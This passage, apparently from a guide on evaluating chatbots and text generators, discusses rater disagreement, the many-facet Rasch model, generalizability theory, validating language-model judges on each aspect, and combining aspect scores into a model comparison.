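An evaluator comparing agreement across aspects should therefore report each coefficient with its confidence interval, the spread of ratings and the typical gap in points between raters. Labels such as "moderate" or "substantial", which researchers often attach to fixed ranges of kappa, are not much help. James points out that the cut-offs are not universally accepted and that a coefficient only makes sense in relation to the task and the data.

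### Three reasons why raters disagree

Raters may disagree because someone was careless, the definition was unclear, or they hold different values. Evaluators can often tell these causes apart, which is not possible from an agreement coefficient.

| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater contradicts an earlier rating of the same output, or works implausibly fast | Attention checks, more time, more raters |
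| Unclear definition | Raters explain their ratings in incompatible ways, and agree after a clarification | Rewrite the definition and repeat the trial |
| Different values | Raters understand the question, repeat their answers later and still disagree | Record the range of views |

For example, two tenants who disagree about whether the rental answer is "complete" may be thinking of different lists of points.

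Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, distinguish noise, which is unwanted variation, from signal, which is differences of belief. They warn against using ever more detailed rules to remove differences of belief, and retell the story of researchers who classified violence on television. The researchers' rules produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

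### DICES and disagreement about safety

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe a dataset built to preserve disagreement about the safety of chatbots. They took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers from several age and ethnic groups, and had every rater judge every conversation. After they removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving the same answer throughout, the remaining 104 had produced 36,400 overall judgements.

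Each rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy breaches. If a rater answered yes to any question, their overall judgement was "unsafe". Just over 60% of these judgements were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

An in-house safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five others verified the label. The expert label differed from the raters' majority vote in 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% it was the other way round. Mistakes by individual raters can't easily explain such a lopsided result, because they largely cancel out in a vote among 104 people. The two groups may hold different values, or the experts, who write the safety guidelines, may have noticed breaches that the other raters had never learned to look for.

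The differences between ethnic groups are also hard to interpret. Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did on a chance-corrected coefficient, but white raters agreed most when measured by the share of raters choosing the most popular answer. Both figures measure agreement within a group, not what the group believed. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from errors and badly designed questions.

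DICES is therefore good evidence that a large, varied group of raters can still disagree about safety after the obviously careless ones are removed, but it is weaker evidence of how much of that disagreement comes from differences in values.

### Whether to average the differences away

One reason to average ratings is that they have to support a single decision, such as whether to release a chatbot or whether a filter should block a message. Kraus and Kroll argue for preserving disagreement, yet they averaged the answers in their own case study. They had to choose between two filters that differed on which questions were too controversial for a company chatbot. Eighty people each judged 10 of 50 such questions, and their agreement was low (alpha = 0.21). The averages suggested that users would want most of the questions blocked, so Kraus and Kroll chose the stricter filter.

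Averages can be reliable even when individuals agree poorly. If one person's ratings have a reliability of *r*, the average of *n* people's ratings has a reliability of

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If we treat the alpha of 0.21 as *r*, the average of the 16 answers per question has a reliability of about 0.81, so another group of 16 similar people would probably put the questions in much the same order. Averaging also reduces the influence of careless answers, which even a carefully collected dataset will contain.

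An argument against averaging is that the result depends on who took part. In DICES, 23 of the 104 raters were Black. Suppose a reply repeated a stereotype about Black people, and all 23 found it unsafe while everyone else found it safe. Only 22% of the judgements would be "unsafe", so the majority label would be "safe". Recruiting more people in the same proportions would not change this. Because an average also hides how divided raters are, James advises publishing a measure of spread along with the coefficient, and says that for subjective tasks it may be better to preserve disagreement than to enforce a single answer.

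But analyzing groups separately can produce false alarms. Suppose an evaluator reviews any conversation that at least a third of the raters in some group call unsafe. If 20% of people in every group find a conversation unsafe, and the evaluator samples 21 raters from each of five groups, there is a 44% chance that at least one group reaches a third. With the usual three to five raters per output, group differences are almost impossible to detect.

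The two sides are partly answering different questions. An average rating is a sensible estimate when there is one right answer, or when the evaluator wants to know what a typical user prefers. It is a poor guide to whether a chatbot is acceptable to everyone it affects. For safety, the evaluator can rank the models by average rating, publish the spread of ratings and look for group differences across many conversations, where chance matters less. The evaluator should set the rule for acting on such differences before anyone sees the results.

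### The many-facet Rasch model

Averaging also doesn't remove the effect of a rater's severity if raters judge different outputs. Suppose two chatbots both deserve an average of 4. A strict rater takes off half a point and a lenient one adds half a point. If the strict rater judges 80% of the first chatbot's answers and 20% of the second's, and the lenient rater judges the rest, the chatbots average 3.7 and 4.3 solely because of how the raters were assigned.

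The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, tries to correct for this. For an output *n*, an aspect *i* and a rater *j*, it predicts the odds of a rating *k* against the rating just below it:

log(probability of *k* / probability of *k* − 1) = *θ*<sub>n</sub> − *δ*<sub>i</sub> − *ρ*<sub>j</sub> − *τ*<sub>k</sub>

Here *θ* is the output's quality, *δ* is how hard it is to score well on the aspect, *ρ* is the rater's severity and *τ* is how hard it is to reach that point on the scale. Suppose an output has a quality of 1.5, clarity has a difficulty of 0.5 and the step from 3 to 4 has a difficulty of 0. For a rater of average severity, 0, the log odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 1, so a 4 is about 2.7 times as likely. For a stricter rater with a severity of 1, the two ratings are equally likely. In practice, all these values are estimated together by finding the ones that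 best fit the full set of ratings.

Researchers can correct for differences in strictness between raters only if the raters score some of the same outputs, or at least form a chain in which each rater shares some outputs with the next. Otherwise, when a rater gives a chatbot low scores, nobody can tell whether the rater is strict or the chatbot is bad.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings that OpenAI had published with a 2020 study of news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 articles, and the summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models. Many summaries had only one rater, but most raters had judged all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, which gave enough overlap for the model. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also tended to avoid the ends of the scale.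 The version of the model used here can capture this habit because it gives each rater separate values of *τ*.

The correction changed the ranking of the models. On the raw averages, one model trained on human feedback ranked third, below a model trained on reference summaries. The human-feedback model's raters included Rater 10, who was unusually severe. But a simpler analysis that ignored who the raters were already ranked it above the other model, so severity doesn't explain every change in rank. The order changed more when the analysis included the raters.

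Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the results a proof of concept. They fitted the model separately for each of the 19 sources because a joint version didn't work. Severity has no natural zero, so the separate fits can't be compared without a common reference point. If each fit treated its own raters as average, a source with mostly strict raters would have its quality underestimated. The severity estimates for a single rater also varied from source to source. This could be chance, since some estimates rest on few ratings, or raters could be stricter with some kinds of summary.

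The standard model assumes that each rater has one severity for all outputs and for the whole job. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) questions this assumption because a rater's severity may drift over time, depend on what is being rated or be affected by the previous output. More complicated versions of the model allow for such changes but need more data.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted the model to the well-known set of 1,600 news summaries, using all eight raters. The model fitted well by the usual checks, with a reliability of 0.86 for the summaries' estimated quality, even though five of the raters were the crowdworkers whose average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. The model can correct for a crowdworker being strict but not for one judging something different, so a good fit doesn't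 guarantee that the raters were measuring the right thing. The rank correlation between the human estimates and those from the paper's seven larger LLM judges was 0.41 with all eight human raters and 0.69 with only the three experts.

In the form above, the model also assumes that each output has a single quality and that aspects differ only in how easy it is to score well on them. The rental answer, which is very clear but has the wrong date, doesn't fit this assumption. The model would give it a middling quality and treat the difference between its ratings as error. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tested the assumption and found it approximately true for their summaries, but a strong halo effect would also make it look true. An evaluator who wants to measure clarity and correctness separately should fit the model to each aspect on its own.

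The estimates of *τ* can also show that a scale has too many points. Each step up should be harder to reach than the one before, and if it isn't, raters are not using the points as intended. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, describe a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated for hate speech. The analysis merged points on seven of the nine five-point questions to get a working scale, leaving four of those questions with only two points. This problem can occur even when agreement is high. When nine language models rated some of the comments, their alpha on the question about violence was 0.758, yet the steps on that question were out of order.

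### Generalizability theory

The easiest way to deal with differences in severity is to have each rater judge every model's answers to the same prompts, so that a strict rater lowers every model's scores equally. The evaluator must then decide whether to pay for more prompts or more raters. Generalizability theory helps with this choice by splitting the variance of the ratings by source.

Suppose several chatbots answer the same prompts and every rater rates every answer. A trial produces these variances for one aspect:

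| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.04 | Some chatbots are better on average |
| Model by prompt | 0.60 | Chatbots do well on different prompts |
| Model by rater | 0.05 | Raters favour different chatbots |
| Remainder | 0.90 | Everything else, including careless ratings |

The evaluator wants to measure the first of these, and the other three get in the way. Differences in prompt difficulty and rater severity are not in the table because they affect all the chatbots equally. With *p* prompts and *r* raters, the reliability of the chatbots' average scores is

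0.04 / (0.04 + 0.60/*p* + 0.05/*r* + 0.90/(*pr*)).

If the budget allows 300 ratings per chatbot, the evaluator can divide them in several ways:

| Prompts | Raters | Error from model by prompt | Error from model by rater | Error from remainder | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.050 | 0.003 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.003 | 0.61 |
| 60 | 5 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.63 |
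| 30 | 10 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.59 |

The remainder is the largest variance, but it doesn't affect the choice because it is always divided by 300. With one rater, the ranking depends too much on that person's taste. With 30 prompts, it depends too much on which prompts the evaluator picked. The best number of prompts is the square root of 300 × 0.60 / 0.05, which is 60, but anything from 30 to 100 is nearly as good.

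Not every rater has to see every prompt, though. If ten raters share 300 prompts and each judges all the chatbots' answers to 30 of them, each chatbot still gets 300 ratings, but the error falls to 0.60/300 + 0.05/10 + 0.90/300 = 0.01 and the reliability rises to 0.80. But no two raters judge the same answer, so the evaluator can't measure agreement or estimate the variances for next time. Having every rater judge a few of the same prompts would solve this with little drawback.

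The best design may differ from one aspect to another. If raters' tastes varied more on tone, so that the model-by-rater variance was 0.20, the best design in which every rater rates every output would use 30 prompts and 10 raters. For correctness, trained raters with a source to check should rarely favour particular chatbots, so adding prompts is likely to help more than adding raters.

Reliability also depends on how different the chatbots are. With 100 prompts and 3 raters, the error in each chatbot's average is typically about 0.16 points, compared with a typical difference of 0.2 points between a chatbot and the overall average. If the variance between chatbots were 0.01 instead of 0.04, reliability would be only 0.28, even if the raters behaved the same way. Reporting the error in points as well is therefore useful, especially before testing whether two particular chatbots differ.

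Scoring students' essays involves a similar trade-off between the number of raters and the number of prompts. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), one human rater needed at least four prompts for each type of task to reach the target reliability, while two raters needed only two prompts per type.

Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, analysed ratings of mathematics lessons by 63 experts who had passed a certification exam and met regularly to align their scoring. On four aspects of teaching, the coefficients were only 0.09 to 0.15. The calculation also counts differences between one teacher's lessons as error, so the low coefficients don't prove that the experts were bad raters. Raters can't learn much about a teacher from one lesson or about a chatbot from one prompt.

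Estimates of these variances can be very uncertain when there are few raters. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates the method on simulated ratings of English learners' written requests. The simulation included only three automated raters, and the estimated variance in their severity was 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. An evaluator who tries out a form with three people will have much the same problem, so it is sensible to check whether the chosen design would still be acceptable if the raters differed several times as much as the trial suggested.

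Rater severity matters again if a chatbot has to reach a fixed score, such as an average of 4 for clarity. Strict raters could then fail every chatbot even if they ranked them perfectly. The evaluator has to add the variances of raters and prompts to the error, which lowers the reliability. In Kishore's simulated human ratings, the reliability of one person's scores is 0.69 for ranking the requests, but only 0.62 for judging them against a fixed score, as calculated from the published variances. With three people, the figures are 0.87 and 0.83.

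None of these calculations counts as error a preference that all the raters share. Kishore biased the automated raters in the simulation toward long texts, so that each extra 9.5 words added about a quarter of a point relative to the human scores. Their combined scores still had a reliability of 0.93. If human raters all liked long answers and some chatbots wrote longer ones, the variance between chatbots would grow and the ratings would look more reliable.

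## Deciding which aspects a language model can rate instead

LLM judges cost much less than people and can rate thousands of outputs overnight, but a judge that can stand in for human raters on one aspect may be no use on another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan et al., 2026) reanalysed ratings of 400 messages in which programmers described changes to their code. Six people had scored each message from 0 to 4 on how well it said what had changed and how well it explained why. The paper used Krippendorff's alpha to compare each LLM judge's scores with the median of the six. To see how well a person would do, it also compared each rater's scores with the median of the other five.

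| | What changed | Why it changed |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

GPT-4 came close to a person on the reasons for a change but fell well short on its content. The newer models did better than GPT-4 on content and worse on reasons. The comparison favored GPT-4, because the study that first tested it had picked the best of several models and prompts, while the newer models got the same prompt without any tuning. Even so, a good result on one aspect would have poorly predicted the result on the other.

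### How often researchers check their judges

In the text generation papers that Yang and colleagues analysed, LLM judges became more common than human evaluation in 2025, when 46% of papers used LLM judges and 43% used human evaluation. Before 2023, fewer than 1% used LLM judges.

Over the whole period, 679 papers used LLM judges, but only 254 of them checked the judges against human raters. Another 179 used both human raters and LLM judges but didn't report a comparison. In about three quarters of those 179, people and LLM judges rated at least one of the same aspects, so a comparison was probably possible.

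To assess how well language models judge each aspect, Yang and colleagues used 70 papers that people had read manually, because automatic extraction lost most of the numbers in tables. The median correlation with human ratings was moderately high for overall quality. For fluency and coherence, it was near or below 0.4, and results varied widely between studies.

Low correlations may not be entirely due to the judges, because ceiling effects and unreliable human ratings can also lower them. If the human average has a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect judge can only reach a correlation of about 0.71, the square root of 0.5.

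Language-model judges and human raters may also have answered different questions. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) looked at three papers that tested judges on the fluency of a well-known set of 1,600 news summaries. One paper used the raters' definition of fluency with a confusing addition about "disfluency", another used its own definition, and the third gave none. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* adds that agreement with human ratings proves little if those ratings aren't valid themselves.

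Of the 679 papers with LLM judges, 433 also had human evaluation, although the figures for 2025 seem to suggest that judges are replacing people. After adjusting for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with LLM judges were 1.28 times as likely as others to report human evaluation. One plausible reason is that researchers who take evaluation seriously do both. Judges may still be replacing people in some fields, such as question answering, where human evaluation fell sharply as the use of judges grew.

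### Judges that confuse aspects

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether an LLM judge's scores change on the right aspect when a text is damaged. They had GPT-4 damage 1,000 texts in 18 ways, such as adding spelling mistakes or contradicting the source, and checked a sample of the results. LLM judges then scored the original and damaged texts on 11 aspects.

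When a text contradicted its source, GPT-3.5's score for non-contradiction fell by 3.68 points on a five-point scale, as it should. But its fluency score also fell by 2.80, although the false sentences were as well written as the true ones. Other errors barely changed the scores they should have lowered. Putting sentences in the wrong order lowered the coherence score by only 0.15, and deleting a sentence lowered the informativeness score by 0.11.

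GPT-4 reacted more reliably than GPT-3.5 to the intended faults, but contradictions and bad grammar affected its scores on unrelated aspects even more. More detailed definitions barely changed GPT-3.5's scores. Explicit instructions to consider only the given aspect helped slightly and inconsistently.

The definitions were clear enough. Hu and colleagues asked 40 people which aspects each kind of damage should affect. With the most detailed definitions, people's answers matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time. But this task is easier than scoring, so the result doesn't show that people would have scored each aspect separately.

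### The CorrGap test

The models in that study are now old. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, tested newer ones with a measure called CorrGap, which needs no damaged texts. CorrGap is based on the idea that a judge who lets clarity affect the correctness rating will make small errors when an answer is equally good on both, and much larger ones when it is clear but wrong, like the rental answer.

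For each text, the researchers converted the human scores to percentiles, since an average score may be 3 on one aspect and 4.5 on another. They then calculated how far the text's percentile on the aspect being tested was from its average percentile on the other aspects. Among texts with the same human score on the tested aspect, the half with the smaller differences went into one group and the half with the larger differences into the other. Splitting the texts this way gives both groups nearly the same spread of human scores. The final step compares the judge's accuracy in the two groups:

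CorrGap = |correlation with human scores, small differences − correlation with human scores, large differences|

If the judge's correlation is 0.60 in the first group and 0.35 in the second, CorrGap is 0.25. A judge that rates each aspect independently should have a CorrGap close to zero.

Li and Chaturvedi tested ten models, with up to three ways of prompting each. Every combination had a statistically significant gap on at least one aspect, and in all the significant cases the judge did worse on the texts with larger differences. The size of the gap depended heavily on the task. These figures are averages for three of the models:

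| Texts | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.21 (consistency with the article) | 0.34 (fluency) |
| Conversations | 0.02 (how engaging) | 0.14 (naturalness) |
| Stories | 0.05 (relevance) | 0.18 (how engaging) |
| Summaries of reviews | 0.12 (consistency of sentiment) | 0.33 (relevance) |

Coherence had a gap of 0.32 in news summaries but 0.05 in stories, so an evaluator can't assume that a judge good at rating coherence in one kind of text will be good at it in another. Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. In a trial with artificial scores that didn't depend on the other aspects, the p-values averaged 0.24, whereas a well-calibrated test would average about 0.5.

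A bigger problem is that CorrGap treats the human scores as the truth. Clear answers tend to be correct as well, so if raters give an answer a 2 for correctness and a 5 for everything else, the 2 is more likely to be a mistake than if they had given it a 2 throughout. The group with larger differences may therefore contain more rating mistakes, and even a perfect judge would then correlate less well with the human scores there.

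Li and Chaturvedi found that raters agreed with one another about as much in that group as in the other, which counts against this explanation. But the experts who rated the news summaries had seen one another's first scores, so they could have agreed because they made the same mistakes.

### Reducing the gap

As in the earlier study, telling the judge to ignore the other aspects didn't help, and the average gap for three models stayed at 0.17. Li and Chaturvedi propose a method called DimCheck for judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score. For each of the other aspects in turn, a model deletes any reasoning that concerns only that aspect. The judge then gives a new score based on what is left. In one example, a judge was rating a summary's relevance, but its reasoning included criticism of inaccuracies and poor organisation. Without those remarks, its score changed to 3,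 the same as the human score.

DimCheck lowered the average gap only slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, and left the correlation with human scores about the same. Editing the reasoning for the news summaries took two hours of computing, compared with 20 minutes for the original ratings.

Language models check facts better when the task is split up, as in FactScore, an older method that breaks a summary into separate claims and has a model check each one against the article. FactScore's gaps were 0.05 to 0.06 and not significant, while an ordinary judge using the same models had gaps of 0.12 to 0.22 on the same aspect.

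### Whether people separate aspects any better

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared the halo effect in language-model judges and people. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting any data. Twelve judges scored 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. Sunkavalli then fitted a many-facet Rasch model to the scores and examined the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted scores. If a judge scores an essay higher than the Rasch model predicts on one aspect and also on the others, the residuals correlate, which suggests a halo effect.

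The planned comparison was between judges who rated Portuguese essays on five aspects and trained human raters who rated English essays on different aspects. The judges' leftover scores correlated at 0.26 on average, compared with 0.15 for the human raters, which made the judges look worse. Because the languages and aspects differed, Sunkavalli added a fairer check, in which 11 judges rated two sets of English essays on the same aspects as two trained raters.

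| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, median | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Judges, range | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.58 |
| The two trained raters | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

One of the two people had a halo effect at least as strong as any judge's. Sunkavalli finds no credible evidence that judges show more halo than trained raters, but calls the question unresolved because the check came after the first result was known.

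The check may also have been unfair to the human raters. When Sunkavalli fitted the model to the human ratings alone, the human raters' figures were only 0.00 to 0.26. When the model includes all 11 judges and only two people, its estimate of an essay's quality mostly reflects the judges' scores. If a person has good reason to rate an essay higher than the judges do, all of that person's scores for it will be above the prediction, which looks like a halo effect.

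The audit and the CorrGap study conflict less than they seem to. The CorrGap study shows that judges do worse when the aspects differ, but it can't show whether people have the same problem, because it uses people's scores as the standard. The audit compares judges with people but has no independent measure of how good each essay is on each aspect. Both results could be right if judges and people are affected to a similar degree. A more direct test would also calculate CorrGap for a person, using the average of the other raters' scores as the standard.

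The two studies also differ on whether a judge should rate each aspect in a separate request to the model. In Sunkavalli's study, separate requests roughly halved the median halo effect in six cheaper judges, from 0.31 to 0.16. Li and Chaturvedi's judges already rated one aspect at a time and still had large gaps. Rating all the aspects together clearly changed the gap for only one of three models, raising it from 0.16 to 0.21.

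Part of Sunkavalli's improvement may come from randomness in the judge's output. A fluctuation in one joint call can raise all the scores at once, but fluctuations in separate calls are unrelated. Separate calls are still a sensible default when they cost little extra, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses them for its main results.

### Which translation errors models miss

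A model can also be good at finding one kind of error and poor at another. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, a study from Apple, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) had four models mark errors in translations under the MQM and ESA schemes. The table shows how much the models' marks overlapped with human raters' marks in the MQM data from the 2023 WMT competition, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

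| Errors | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| Major | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.43 |
| Minor | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32 to 0.37 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.30 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02 to 0.06 |

The best models nearly matched people on mistranslations and major errors but did much worse on minor ones. This gap matters most when comparing good translation systems, which may differ only in minor errors. A stronger judge might do better, because the four models were weaker than the best available at the time and the researchers turned reasoning off or set it low for three of them. Matching people was also not a high standard, since they had low agreement with each other on many types of error.

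The models did worst at rating translations into Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of these translations were actually in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. People consistently followed the instruction to give zero to a translation in the wrong variety, but the models gave these translations high scores because they were accurate. A model could similarly give a high score to a rental chatbot that correctly explains Scottish law to a tenant in England.

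For English–Hindi and English–Thai, Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings matched one round of human ratings much more closely than the other. Almaghout and colleagues suggest using such differences to find faulty human ratings. The evaluator should then have someone reread both rounds, because the round closer to the model's ratings isn't necessarily the better one, especially if its raters used AI.

### How to check a judge on each aspect

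Suppose the evaluator of the rental chatbot wants a judge to take over some of the work. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Take about 150 answers from all the chatbots under test, and have at least four suitable people rate each one. Lawyers should rate correctness and tenants clarity.
2. Give the judge the same definitions, scale and source material as the people, and have it rate each aspect in a separate call.
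3. For each aspect, leave out one person at a time. Compare that person's ratings, and then the judge's, with the average of the remaining people.
4. Calculate how many points higher or lower than the people the judge scores on average.
5. Give the judge the same kind of planted pairs that test human raters for the halo effect.
6. Decide in advance how far below a person the judge may fall on each aspect.

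The results might look like this, with correlations in the middle columns:

| Aspect | A person | The judge | Judge's average difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.70 | 0.71 | −0.1 points | Use the judge |
| Clarity | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.8 points | Use the judge, but correct its scores |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.45 | +0.6 points | Keep people |
| Tone | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.0 points | Find out why people disagree |

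At the rating speeds assumed earlier, the trial takes about 17 hours, compared with 83 hours for three people to rate 1,000 answers. Checking facts would make both take longer. With 150 answers, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.69, so the trial can detect a large shortfall but not a small one.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical test for this decision. If different people rated different answers, the evaluator can use *AltRA-Test* (2026) instead. It repeatedly draws sets of human ratings, replaces one rating in each with the model's, and tests whether agreement falls by more than an allowed margin. About 100 outputs are often enough. In real data, models passed in about half the cases, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

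Passing such a test isn't enough if the judge shares a bias with the raters, such as trusting a confident tone, which is why the evaluator needs the pairs in step 5. The evaluator also needs human ratings even when several judges agree. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges rated legal texts and agreed with one another much more than the human raters did, but even the best judge's rankings had a correlation of only 0.33 with people's.

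Step 4 matters because a correlation doesn't show how harshly a judge scores. Sunkavalli's 12 judges all correlated at 0.47 to 0.56 with human scores on the Portuguese essays, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a scale of 1,000. Subtracting each judge's average difference, estimated from 100 essays that people had scored, reduced the typical error from 191 to 160 points. Much of the remaining error came from judges ranking the essays differently from people.

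Updating the model can undo the correction. Scores fell by 133 points when Sunkavalli switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. The evaluator should use a fixed version and keep some of the human-rated answers to test any new version. Rescoring 20 essays would usually have been enough to detect four of the five version changes in the audit.

Rare faults need their own test set, because a random sample of 150 answers may contain none. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that raw agreement between LLM judges was inflated because they gave most outputs the same label, such as "safe". The judges agreed particularly poorly on cultural sensitivity.

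### What to do when the raters disagree

In the invented results for tone, the judge did better than a person only because people hardly agreed with each other. Before testing the judge again, the evaluator has to find out why they disagreed and settle any disputed fact or unclear definition.

Looking only at disputed outputs can also make a judge seem better than people when it isn't. A study by He and colleagues found this in ratings of how fully short summaries described pieces of computer code. Where all three raters gave different scores, their agreement was close to zero, while GPT-4-turbo's agreement with their median was 0.41 to 0.45. The researchers then treated one rater as the judge and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. That rater appeared to beat the other two by 0.39 to 0.48, while GPT-4-turbo, tested the same way, appeared to beat them by only 0.26 to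 0.30. The model's apparent advantage came largely from selecting summaries on which the raters disagreed, which guaranteed that their agreement would be low.

Sometimes more than one rating is reasonable. Suppose ten raters decide whether a blunt reply to a tenant is disrespectful, and six answer "no" and four answer "yes". The majority label is "no", so a language model judge that outputs "yes" counts as wrong. But if five of the six would also have accepted "yes", then nine of the ten raters find the judge's answer reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking raters to tick every answer they consider reasonable. The evaluator can then compare how often the raters and the judge select each answer.

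Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The usual method of comparing judges with a single label picked a judge that performed up to 34% worse than the one their method picked. The size of that difference depends partly on the researchers' modeling assumptions about which other answers people would have accepted, because the usual datasets record only one choice per rater.

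If people disagree about an aspect such as offensiveness because they hold different values, a language model judge that gives one verdict can't represent them all, and running it many times only shows how much its own answers vary. People from the affected groups should keep rating that aspect. The judge can still save them time by picking out the outputs most likely to cause offence, as long as they also rate a random sample of the rest to find out what it misses.

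## Comparing models and reporting the result

Once people or LLM judges have rated the outputs, the evaluator has an average for each model on each aspect and usually has to say which model is better. Suppose a letting agency tests two chatbots on 100 tenancy questions:

| | Correctness | Clarity | Safety | Total, equal weights | Total, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 4.2 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.13 | 4.16 |
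| Chatbot B | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.27 | 4.12 |

B wins if the three aspects count equally, and A wins if correctness counts for 60%. The ratings are the same in both cases.

### Combining the aspects

The simplest solution is to choose weights and publish them, so that readers who disagree can use their own. It also helps to report the weights at which the winner changes. For example, if clarity and safety share the remaining weight equally, A wins whenever correctness gets more than about 54%. The evaluator should fix the weights before seeing the ratings, because someone who has seen them could choose weights that make a preferred model win.

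Equal weights don't give every aspect an equal influence. B leads by 0.8 points on clarity, while A leads by 0.3 on correctness and 0.1 on safety, so clarity decides which total is higher. *TEXTCANVASBENCH* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026) used software to score AI-generated posters, slides and other images full of text. It gave letter shapes, accuracy of the text, layout and meaning 25% each, and published all four scores beside the total so that the total would not hide different kinds of failure. But the score for meaning is itself a total of five components, weighted from 5% to 45%. A reader with other priorities would need those component scores too.

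An evaluator can also estimate the weights from overall preferences. Users choose between pairs of answers, raters score the same answers on each aspect, and a regression finds the weights that best predict the choices, much as in the regression of overall scores on error types. Suppose each point is worth 0.5 for correctness, 1.5 for clarity and 0.3 for safety. For a pair of answers with the averages in the table, the log odds that a user prefers A are

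0.5 × 0.3 − 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = −1.02,

so about one user in four would choose A. These weights describe what users notice, so they will be too low for errors that tenants can't see and, as with the rare error types, unreliable for safety if nearly all the answers are safe. The method is good for predicting which chatbot people will like and poor for deciding how much an error should count.

Any weighted total also lets clear writing make up for dangerous advice. To prevent this, the evaluator can set a safety requirement and compare only the models that meet it. The requirement should limit the share of dangerous answers, since an average safety score hides rare ones. Showing that a model meets a strict limit takes many answers. If raters find no dangerous answer among *n*, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A hundred harmless answers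 are therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 3%, and showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 answers, all harmless.

The last option is to publish the separate scores without a total. Gehrmann and colleagues argue that a single number can't fully characterise a system that generates text. They cite a reanalysis of human ratings of summaries from 2004, in which language quality had almost no correlation with how well a summary covered its source, so a total would have been a poor guide to either. But the agency still has to choose a chatbot, and it will then weigh the aspects privately. It can avoid this only if one model does at least as well as its rival on every aspect, because then the weights can't change the order.

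For the rental chatbot, it makes sense to set a minimum safety score, report the separate scores of the models that meet it, and give a total with stated weights for readers who want one.

### Unequal steps on a scale

Averaging ratings assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is worth the same as the step from 4 to 5, which raters may not have intended. Suppose that on a correctness scale, 5 means no errors, 4 means a trivial slip and 2 means a wrong date. One chatbot gets seventy 5s and thirty 2s, for an average of 4.1. Another gets a 4 for all 100 answers. The first has the higher average, although it gave a wrong date 30 times. If a trivial slip counted as 4.5 instead, the second would win, 4.5 to 4.1, even though the points on the scale would still be in the same order.

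Readers can see this problem if the evaluator publishes how many answers got each rating. If one model's share of answers at or above each point on the scale is at least as large as its rival's, its lead doesn't depend on the size of the steps between points. Neither chatbot in this example meets that condition, so the evaluator can compare the share of answers that reach a meaningful point, such as 4, or use the many-facet Rasch model to estimate the size of the steps.

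### Several ratings of one prompt

If three people rate both chatbots' answers to 100 questions, the evaluator has 300 differences between A and B on each aspect. These differences are not independent, because a question about email, for example, may happen to suit B, and all three raters will then favour B on it.

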